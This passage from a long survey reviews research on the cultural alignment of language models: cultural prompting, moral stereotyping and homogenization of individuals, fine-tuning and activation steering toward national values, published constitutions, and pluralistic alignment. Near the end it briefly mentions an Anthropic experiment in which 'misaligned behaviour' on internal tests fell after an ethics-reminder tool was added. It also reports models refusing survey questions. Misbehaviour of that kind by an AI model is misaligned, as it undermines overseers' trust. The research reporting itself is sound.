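| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For the other 19–29% of countries, naming the country made no difference or made the fit worse. GPT-4o's average remaining error was 1.57, about the distance between its default answers and Uruguay's.

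Results varied widely between countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. When a model's default answers are already that close to a country's, almost any change makes the fit worse, so some failures were to be expected. But Finland ended up as far away as the average country had been before the prompt named a country. Taiwan, which did not start close, also moved farther away, from 2.40 to 3.94.

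Later tests with other models gave similar results. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* repeated the procedure on five models whose parameters anyone can download, using the instruction "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. The average distance fell for all five. For Llama 3.3 it fell from 2.22 to 0.97, and for Llama 4 from 2.82 to 2.01. The researchers then used software to rewrite the instruction to reduce the distance for some countries, and tested the rewritten version on others. The best rewriting method lowered Llama 4's distance to 0.82, but Llama 3.3 did better with the original instruction. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), which covered six countries, cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven of eight models, though the results for France were much worse than expected.

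### Playing a role or making a forecast

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the different requests on newer models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. Their baseline was each model's answer in English with no country named. They measured how much closer each prompt brought the answer to real survey responses, with all distances on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the answer moved further away.

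| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from…" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from…" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from… would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone does little, as the first row shows and as Vicario and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini. Three of the four models did best when they made a forecast, and Claude did equally well with a role. Even the larger gains are modest. Forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from 0.343 to 0.270.

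That distance could not have reached zero, because the model gave one answer per question while people's answers are spread over several options. For questions with ordered options, the best-scoring answer is the country's median. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model could reproduce the disagreement among people in that country.

The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's forecasts even moved away from people's answers. All the models improved most on religion and did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, greatly overestimated how much people in India trust institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China reported.

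Tao and colleagues' results for Jordan and Finland fit this pattern. Models seem to have a rough picture of the best-known differences between societies. That picture helps when a society is far from the default in a well-known way, but it is less useful for telling a Finn from a Dane.

### Errors in a consistent direction

A rough picture can also contain systematic errors. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and two colleagues published in PNAS in March 2026, compared models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries to a questionnaire on the six moral foundations. The models had to estimate how the average person in each country would answer.

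Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* that the researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost two years before the paper appeared, so current models may not make exactly the same errors.

The GPT models overestimated how important some moral concerns are to people, especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity. They also tended to overestimate overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

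The error about purity is serious because purity is among the few values on which societies seem to really differ. An assistant that underestimates its importance will tend to miss what sets some societies apart.

To check whether using English explained the result, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in local languages across nine countries and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A different questionnaire, based on the seven kinds of cooperation and covering 63 countries, showed the same pattern. The main survey was online, so its participants may be better educated and more internationally connected than others in their countries. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that doesn't remove this bias.

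People make similar mistakes about each other. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, a 2012 study, participants who answered a moral questionnaire as a typical conservative gave concerns about harm an average rating of 2.46. Actual conservatives in the sample gave them 3.43. So it would be unfair to hold models to a standard that a human adviser from another society would also fail. But a widely used model repeats the same misjudgments to far more people than one adviser could reach.

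### Describing one person

The PNAS study asked whether models get a country's average right. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked what happens to individuals when a model receives a profile. They took 1,000 real participants in the World Values Survey, along with their answers to 55 questions, and had seven models answer the same questions in three conditions:

- **No profile:** the model answers from its general perspective.
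- **Profile:** the model first reads a list of facts about the participant, including age, education, occupation, social class, continent and whether they are an immigrant.
- **Dialogue:** the model first reads a conversation in which the participant appears to ask for career or investment advice and mentions such facts along the way. Language models wrote these conversations, with GPT-5 playing the participant.

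They measured accuracy by correlating the model's 55 answers for each participant with the participant's own, then averaging over all participants. They also calculated a homogenization rate to test whether the answers resembled the person or only the person's group. For example, a 57-year-old man counts as homogenized if the model's answers for him are closer than his own to the median answer to each question among people his age. The rate is the share of people who count as homogenized, averaged over six ways of grouping them.

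Another randomly chosen member of the group, answering in the man's place, would be closer to the middle than he is about half the time, so the human baseline is 50%.

| Model | Accuracy: no profile | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: dialogue | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
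| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

(The dialogue columns average the two topics.)

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, but all five homogenized people more than the baseline. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5 72B, also had the highest homogenization rate. Profiles also made the small Qwen model homogenize people, but did not make it more accurate.

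A model could get a high rate by giving everyone average answers, whatever their profile. To rule this out, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times, so the 57-year-old might be grouped with people in their twenties, and recalculating the rate each time. For the five models that profiles had helped, the real groups produced a significantly higher rate than the shuffled ones on all six attributes. These models were therefore moving people toward their own groups. The test doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.1's 80.8% comes from this, and with 1,000 people even a small excess is detectable.

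With dialogues, the rate fell for every model, and to below 50% for five of them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact list of facts leads a model to rely on a group prototype, while a conversation presents the same facts along with evidence about the individual. They also tested four models with 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three gave answers clearly further from the middle of the group than with a profile.

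The dialogues reduced stereotyping, but there is little sign that they helped the models describe individuals. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were less accurate after reading a dialogue than when they knew nothing about the participant. Random answers would also be far from the group's middle, which may be why the small Llama model has the lowest rate and the worst accuracy with profiles. The PRISM check measured only distance from the middle, so it can't show whether the dialogues brought the models' answers closer to the participants' own.

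More information about values didn't help in a preliminary test either. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1, as well as the profile, value statements derived from the survey, its homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The statements were correlated with demographic groups, so the result may be a poor guide to what would happen if a user described her own views.

### Right about the group and wrong about the person

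A model can become more accurate overall while misdescribing more of the people it used to describe correctly. Suppose again that seven in ten people in the 25-year-old's society would side with her parents about the job abroad, and three in ten with her. Suppose also that a model has to predict each person's view from only where they live.

| What the model answers | People whose view it gets right | Share of answers siding with the parents |
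| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the daughter (its default) | 30% | 0% |
| Always the parents | 70% | 100% |
| The parents 70% of the time, at random | 58% | 70% |

Naming the society might move the model from the first row to the second. Its accuracy would more than double, and a researcher would report a large improvement in cultural fit. But the model would no longer give the minority's view, so it would be wrong about everyone in the minority, including all the people it was right about before.

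In the third row, the model reproduces the society's disagreement exactly but predicts fewer people's answers correctly, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model given only someone's group can't both maximize its accuracy about individuals and reproduce the group's real range of views. Similarly, a statistician who had only Zhong and colleagues' profiles and was trying to minimize error would guess near the middle of the group every time and have a homogenization rate close to 100%. A high rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model is handling the profile badly, since the profile may just contain little information about the person.

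For five of the seven models, though, the differences between demographic groups were larger in the models' answers than in people's. Good guessing doesn't explain this, because a careful statistician would not exaggerate the differences.

### When the group average is the right target

One defence of cultural prompting is that a group average is often what the user wants. This is a good defence for questions about the group itself. A journalist who asks what most Jordanians think about divorce needs the majority view and perhaps its size. An analyst comparing how two countries' governments describe the same event may need to know what each public takes for granted. The defence also works for questions about manners, which depend on what people generally expect.

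For these tasks, the model can answer with a forecast, and asking for one also works best. The remaining problem is accuracy, and the errors are largest for the societies that outsiders are most likely to ask about.

Simulated respondents should reflect the range of views in a society as well as the average. A company might run a simulated focus group on its assistant in B to discover an objection that one participant in eight would raise. If all eight simulated participants give the majority's view, the company misses the objection and sees what looks like unanimous approval. For this use, a homogenization rate near 50% is desirable, and 83% is a defect. Yao and colleagues also found that simulations show less diversity than real communities. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* quotes Zewail's conclusion that social scientists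 should not replace human participants with language models. Using simulated participants to find confusing questions before a real survey seems harmless enough, because real people then answer the survey.

The defence is weakest for personal advice, because the 25-year-old may disagree with her neighbours. The average is useful information about what she will face if she accepts the job, but it is a poor substitute for asking her what she wants and how her own parents are likely to react.

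### What a prompt changes in the system

On Van de Poel's account, standing instructions can be part of what a system embodies if they work, though the model goes back to its default answers once someone deletes them. So the question is whether an instruction such as "answer as people in B would" changes the advice the model gives families or only how it describes B.

Nearly all the tests of cultural prompting use survey questions, so the existing evidence mostly shows how well models can describe a society's views. Tao and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict how models behave in everyday use. Three of the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested were more accurate when asked to predict a society's answers than when asked to answer as a member of it. The prompt closest to ordinary use, in which a user mentions her country, improved GPT-5.4's and Gemini's answers even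 less than the role prompt did, and it moved Qwen's answers slightly away from people's.

Even if the company's instruction changes the advice, the model may act on a caricature of B, for example by telling every daughter to obey because "family comes first here". The assistant would then fail to embody respect between parents and children, although the company designed it to, just as the faulty pacemaker fails to embody well-being.

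## Retraining and steering a model toward a society's values

A prompt doesn't change the model itself. To change it, the company can fine-tune it on examples from B or use activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs without changing its parameters.

### What goes into fine-tuning

Survey answers are the cheapest training data, but a survey has few questions, so researchers often have a language model reword them to produce synthetic examples. Developers can also use encyclopedia articles about a society or short scenarios that illustrate its norms. Conversations and answers written by local people, such as those in PRISM and Re3Culture, more closely resemble an assistant's real work but cost more to collect.

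For a question x with target answer y, training adjusts the parameters to reduce −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. What the model learns about disagreement depends on which answers the developer supplies. Suppose again that seven in ten people in B would side with the parents about the job abroad. If the training data contain both views in that proportion, the quantity to reduce is

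L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model sides with the parents. L is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model learns the real split. If the data contain only the majority's answer, L is −log p, which is lowest at p = 1, and the model learns to side with the parents every time.

### CultureLLM and a retest

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) trained a model for each of nine cultures, which they defined by language, using 50 questions from the World Values Survey with one target answer per question. The Arabic answers were averages for Jordan and Iraq, and the Spanish ones were averages for Mexico and Argentina. The target answer to the claim that men make better political leaders than women was "strongly agree" for the Arabic model and "disagree" for the English one.

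GPT-4 reworded each question, and software discarded versions whose meaning seemed to have changed. This added 500 examples per culture. Fifty people rated how well a sample kept the original meaning, giving an average of 4.60 out of 5. The filter missed some errors, including one of the paper's examples, in which making one's parents proud became bringing "vanity" to them.

Training GPT-3.5 this way cost about $6 per model. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 59 datasets, with tasks such as spotting offensive language, hate speech and spam. The trained models scored 8.1% higher than ordinary GPT-3.5. Adding more generated examples helped up to a point, but going from 500 to 1,000 made results worse.

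Detecting insults has something to do with values, because what counts as an insult varies between cultures, but detecting spam has very little to do with them. The trained models may also have done better simply because they were more decisive. They usually gave a clear verdict, while GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it couldn't judge a sentence without context.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *From Surveys to Narratives*, when they repeated the procedure on open models. Survey training cut the share of unusable answers from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B from 21.2% to 10.8%, but its average score on offensive language fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The base version's score rose from 23.8 to 27.2. The researchers concluded that survey training makes a model better at following instructions, but not necessarily at understanding cultural values.

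The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. They trained one adapter for each of ten cultures. To check whether the adapters had learned anything specific to their cultures, they ran every adapter on every culture's test. For each test, they divided the score of that culture's own adapter by the highest score any adapter achieved, then averaged these ratios across the ten cultures. The average is 1 if no adapter beats a culture's own adapter on that culture's test.

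With survey data alone, Llama had a distinctiveness score of 0.76. Adding NormAd, a collection of scenarios about social norms, raised the score to 0.89 and improved Llama's detection of offensive language by about 11 points. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen each gained only 0.02 in distinctiveness, and their detection scores hardly changed. When the researchers also added Wikipedia articles, all three models' distinctiveness scores dropped to their survey-only levels or below, so adding more text about a culture doesn't always help.

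The distinctiveness score also has a weakness. Ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1, because each would tie for best on every test. Qwen had the highest scores, between 0.86 and 0.94, but possibly only because its adapters barely differed.

### Training on the groups a model fits worst

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried a more targeted correction. They studied Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using survey data from the United States, Slovakia and China. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which that wave of the survey left out. They divided respondents into 63 profiles by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times per profile to rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in the person's life.

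The average human answer was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The researchers compared the models with people using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps the models' answers would have to move along the scale to match people's answers. They divided this distance by 9 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

Before training, no model fitted its home country best. Qwen fitted the Chinese profiles worst, at a distance of 0.436, because it mostly gave fairly religious answers for people who often answer 1. Bielik's distances were 0.173 for China, 0.249 for Slovakia and 0.288 for the United States.

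The researchers then picked the five profiles that each model fitted worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They trained an adapter on each group's most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion, so any improvement on the God question would have to carry over from other subjects. They didn't retrain Gemma because their software gave them no access to its parameters.

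The table shows the average change in distance. A minus sign means a better fit.

| Profiles | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five target profiles | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American profiles | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak profiles | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese profiles | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five of its targets, while Qwen got worse on four and stayed the same on one. Czolgowski and Iyasele take Bielik's improvement as a sign that it learned how certain kinds of Americans answer surveys in general. But Bielik's answers rose for nearly everyone, which improved its results for Slovaks and made them much worse for the Chinese profiles. Qwen's answers for its Chinese targets also rose, even though its training data came from a very secular population. If the adapters had learned about the people in the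 data, the two models' answers should have moved in opposite directions.

The researchers suggest that Qwen failed because it is smaller or because its earlier preference tuning made it harder to change, though they can't separate these explanations. Another problem is that the training target was the most common answer. A model that always gave the most common American answer, 10, would be (10 − 6.7) / 9 ≈ 0.37 away from the American public, which is worse than Bielik's fit before any training.

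Bielik's average change across the 58 profiles that weren't targets was too small to be statistically significant, because gains for Slovak profiles offset part of the losses for Chinese ones. Before training, Bielik's five worst profiles were all American, and afterwards they were all Chinese people aged 50 or over. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance more than tripled.

The study used only one test question and three countries, so it can't show how often this happens. Its result is still a good reason for the company to check the fit for B's older women separately, and to check A again after training on B.

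### How steering works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Activation steering changes that list on the way:

h′ = h + αv

- h is the hidden state at a chosen layer.
- v is the steering vector, a list of the same length that points in the direction of the desired change.
- α is a number that sets the strength of the change. A negative α pushes the other way.
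- h′ is the changed hidden state, which the model uses from there on.

To find v, researchers can write pairs of texts that differ in the value they express. One text might describe the 25-year-old's job offer and end with her accepting it, and the other might end with her staying because her parents object. The researchers run the model on both, record the hidden states and subtract one from the other. With n pairs,

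v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the hidden states for the two versions of pair i. Subtracting removes most of what the versions share, such as the job and the parents, and averaging over many pairs weakens whatever is peculiar to one story. But v picks up any consistent difference between the two sides. If the independent endings were also usually more cheerful, steering would make the model more cheerful too.

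### Steering toward four countries

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) looked for such directions along the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. It avoided direct survey questions because models often refuse to answer them or choose a middle score. With a detailed prompt, Llama refused 30% of these questions, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10.

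Instead, they turned ten survey questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. For example, the question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Half of the dilemmas served to find the directions and half to test them. The researchers didn't have the model write an answer. They read its internal scores for the letters A and B, which gives a probability even when the model would have avoided the question:

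P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

Here z₊ is the score for the letter of the secular or self-expressive option, and z₋ is the score for the other.

As a check on the dilemmas, 65 people in Vietnam answered both the survey questions and matching scenarios. For six of the ten questions, their survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the scenarios. For one of those six, trust, the correlation was negative (−0.30), so the trust scenarios probably measure something else. Scenarios are closer to everyday decisions than ratings are, but they need this kind of testing too.

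The researchers steered three small open models toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The steering vector contained nothing about any country. A prompt described a typical citizen, and α determined how far the model moved. The table gives the distance from the country's position on the map for two of the four countries.

| Target and model | Default | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and steering |
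| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, Gemma | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| India, Llama | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| India, Qwen | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Denmark, Gemma | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Denmark, Llama | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Denmark, Qwen | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |

Steering added a lot for Qwen and fairly little for Llama. For Gemma, it greatly improved the fit with India but left the fit with Denmark worse than it was with the prompt alone. The company therefore couldn't assume that a method that worked for one model or society would work for another.

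This success is partly a result of the study's design. The detailed prompt stated the country's typical answers to the same ten survey questions that determine its position on the map, and the researchers chose α to bring the model as close as possible to that position. They tested the models on new dilemmas, so the models hadn't just memorised answers. But the result mainly shows that researchers can move a model to a chosen point on the map, not that the model understands the country at that point.

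A prompt can even produce a good position on the map when its description is wrong. The prompts describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy". People in both countries usually report being fairly happy in surveys, so the researchers probably read the scale backwards.

### When one axis moves the other

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this by dividing the unintended movement by the intended movement, so 0 would mean perfect control. With steering alone, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding a prompt reduced Llama's to 0.53 but barely changed Gemma's. In workplace scenarios, the ratio stayed at 0.80 or more for all three models even with a prompt.

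The two axes are also correlated among people, at 0.474 across countries, and the researchers suggest that the models reflect this link. On that view, a model that became more secular without becoming more self-expressive would represent the differences between societies less realistically.

The two figures measure different things and can be compared only roughly. If countries are equally spread out on both axes, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average about 0.47 units higher on the other. The models moved 0.72 to 0.81 units. The axes therefore seem more strongly linked in the models than across countries, though this depends on the assumption about spread.

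Even a model that matched the human correlation perfectly would have trouble reaching countries that lie off the usual diagonal, such as Japan and the United States, if it could only move along that diagonal.

Coupling also matters when the company wants to change a single value. Suppose it wants the assistant in B to show more respect for parents' authority. Respect for authority belongs to the traditional end of one axis, while rejection of homosexuality belongs to the survival end of the other. Because the axes are coupled, steering toward tradition could also make the assistant less accepting of a gay son, which the company did not intend. The coupling may accurately summarize how countries differ on average, but it is a fault for someone trying to build in a particular value.

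### Steering toward local content

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used the same formula to make stories and other creative writing more local. They found their vectors with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features that people can often interpret. From 4,334 statements about 22 countries, they identified the features that best distinguished the countries. One feature, which responded to olives and olive oil, was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. For each country, v was the difference between its average features and those of the other countries, translated back into the model's hidden state.

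Two language models compared steered text from Gemma-2-9B with text it produced from a prompt containing "I am from" and the country's name. They judged the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. On rare cultural detail, they favored the steered text in 53% and the prompted text in 17%. These figures probably overstate the advantage of steering, because the researchers chose α for each country so that the steered text would score higher than the prompted text on faithfulness.

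Steering alone won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand but only 5 for Egypt, where it lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. This suggests that the model encodes more about some cultures than it normally uses, and that drawing this information out can require both steering and naming the country in the prompt.

These tests concern cultural content more than values. A steered model might set the 25-year-old's story in a Thai market and describe the food correctly, but then have her leave for the job abroad without considering her parents. Khanuja and colleagues also warn that strong steering can produce caricatures.

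### Whether the change carries over

Giving advice to a family is different from answering a survey or a forced-choice question, so the company needs to know whether a change in those answers carries over to free text. Li and colleagues tested their trained models on 65 open-ended questions, and the models did better than GPT-3.5 in eight of nine cultures. However, GPT-4 wrote the questions and Google's Gemini Pro judged the answers, so this is weak evidence that people from those cultures would prefer the trained models' answers.

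A change can also affect one part of life more than another. When Dang and colleagues tested the same steering in different settings, Qwen moved in opposite directions in legal and workplace scenarios, which partly cancelled out in the average. When a prompt was added to the steering, models were most likely to overshoot their targets in legal scenarios. So an assistant could match B overall while being too traditional about inheritance law and not traditional enough about a boss's authority.

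Retraining usually reduces a model's general ability slightly. Li and colleagues found no loss on most of their reasoning and mathematics tests. Adilazuarda and colleagues' figures show that survey training lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 45.4 to 42.8, although their text describes an improvement. Training on surveys and norm scenarios together raised the score to 50.4, while training on norm scenarios alone lowered it to 19.6, probably because the model stopped following the test's instructions.

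Steering combined with a detailed prompt reduced accuracy on a similar test from 73.4% to 70.0% for Qwen and from 60.8% to 53.6% for Gemma. The prompt alone lowered Gemma's accuracy to 56.2%, so steering caused only part of its loss.

Later training can undo these changes. A steering vector depends on the hidden states of the model it came from, so the same vector may have a different effect on a new version. If the company switched versions, it would have to find v and choose α again. Fine-tuning a model on one society's answers can also spoil its fit with another society. For example, less than 15 minutes of training on American answers spoiled Bielik's fit with the Chinese profiles.

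If the company trained a single model for B and then for A, the second round of training could undo much of the gain for B. Separate adapters would avoid this, but the assistant would have to select the right society's adapter for each family.

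## Written principles, plural answers and separate national models

Fine-tuning and steering both need a target that someone has already chosen. Some developers write their targets in a document that outsiders can read and dispute. Others want models to give several answers to a contested question, and still others build separate models for particular countries. These approaches place values partly in rules and institutions, which, according to Van de Poel, can also embody values.

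### How a written principle reaches a model

A written principle affects a model only once training turns it into judgments about particular answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of a principle, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten versions. The model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices replace human ratings in preference tuning.

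In 2023 Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The company then trained a research model on the rules that had broad support. A list that Anthropic (2023) published includes the instruction "Choose the response that is least likely to judge and condemn users."

The model still has to determine what counts as condemning someone. Suppose the 25-year-old in B asks how to tell her parents that she is taking the job. A reply that mentions what she owes them could look like condemnation or like ordinary good advice, and a model that already favors independence will probably treat it as condemnation. Requiring broad support also creates a problem when participants split over whether the family or the individual comes first, because no principle on the subject passes and the model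 keeps whatever default it had.

### What OpenAI changed after asking 1,000 people

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, which the company calls a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI says it checks whether models follow the Model Spec with 596 test prompts covering all of its policy sections. These prompts test whether a model follows the document, so a model could pass every one and still suit few people in B.

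OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

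That figure is hard to interpret because the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's even where the Spec gave no guidance. The figure is also an average over all participants, so it can't show whether Kenyans or Japanese people agreed with the Spec less than Americans did.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to narrower audiences, but OpenAI refused to allow this. It postponed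 a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI had fair grounds to refuse tailored political content, since people who judge one answer at a time have little reason to consider what happens when a campaign sends a million of them. But the refusal also means that the public only advised OpenAI, which made the final decision. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant, and the changes reported by LLMBase don't address the questions about family and authority on which A and B differ.

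### What a short list of criteria leaves out

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of people's reasons from the same study. Participants rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the full version of the dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

One prompt is a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and no answer could satisfy everyone's criteria. Some criteria call for an answer without moral or religious commentary. Others call for Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice, or for a discussion of men's power over women.

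A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt. For the Senegal prompt, these are a neutral tone, factual economic advantages with citations, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. This version omits the Islamic context, which may be what people in a Senegalese village would miss most. Each prompt had on average about 17 participants, all of whom read English, so probably few of them knew rural Senegal first-hand.

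Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Their main test doesn't detect the loss of less common views. When they used the criteria to rank three answers to a prompt, the full version agreed with the crowd's average ranking on 75% of pairs and the short version on 76%. A criterion that matters to only a few people has little effect on an average ranking, so a developer who judged the criteria by this test would see no reason to keep that criterion.

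### What Anthropic's constitution leaves open

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution consists mostly of priorities and reasons rather than rules. Anthropic defines "good values" as ethical care combined with practical wisdom, and denies that there is a fixed set of correct values. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says the company wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and describes this as one of the constitution's principles.

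The constitution also sets defaults, which the companies that deploy Claude and their users can change, and seven hard constraints, which nobody can change. No instruction can permit Claude to help with weapons that could cause mass casualties, but a company that runs debate practice may switch off the default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics. A family counselling service in B could similarly adapt Claude a good deal by changing its defaults.

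But the defaults still favour some answers over others. The constitution tells Claude to respect users' right to decide matters within their own life and purview, but the 25-year-old and her parents disagree about whether the job is hers alone to decide. In the care-home case, the son is the user, so Claude gives weight to his instructions. His mother is a third party, whose interests Claude should consider but whose instructions it need not follow. The norm in A that nobody may move a parent against her will would have to come from Claude's own ethical judgment or from the service's instructions.

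Outside experts commented on Anthropic's constitution while the company was writing it. By May 2026 Anthropic had also talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Scientific American reports that these talks expanded beyond Christian thinkers, and that an April meeting included people from Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox traditions. One participant in an earlier meeting said that everyone was interested in listening, but that it wasn't clear what to do with the information.

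Anthropic said the discussions might inform the constitution, but it announced no change to the text. It also described an experiment that grew out of them, in which researchers gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Such a tool may help a model act on its values, but those values could still suit one culture better than another.

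### Three forms of pluralism

A developer who doesn't want to pick one society's answer can try to have the model represent several. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. One of these, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. The table shows what each form would mean for the 25-year-old, assuming again that seven in ten people in her society side with her parents.

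| Form | What the model does | Its answer about the job abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers in one reply | Sets out the case for going and the case for staying, with the reasons people give for each |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | Advises her to put her parents' wishes first if she asks for the majority view in B, and to follow her own if she asks for the view common in A |
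| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population does | Sides with her parents in about 70% of conversations and with her in about 30% |

The Overton reply is probably the most useful one for the 25-year-old, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. If people in B consider it unthinkable for a daughter to leave against her parents' wishes, choosing the answers based on opinion there might exclude the one she most needs to hear.

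The distributional form is better suited to simulating surveys than to giving advice. Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that standard alignment methods may reduce distributional pluralism, in line with the earlier calculation for preference tuning.

Current models also fall well short of Overton pluralism. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), more than a thousand Americans judged how well replies from eight models represented their views. On average, each model covered fewer than half of the distinct viewpoints. Most of the leading models' developers are based in the United States, so coverage may well be worse elsewhere.

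### Many small models around a large one

Modular pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to provide all three forms with a single system. It pairs a large general model with smaller ones, each fine-tuned on text from one community. For an Overton reply, every community model comments on the question and the large model combines the comments. For a steerable reply, the large model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on it.

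For a distributional reply, the large model answers separately in light of each comment, and the system averages the results:

p(y) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y)

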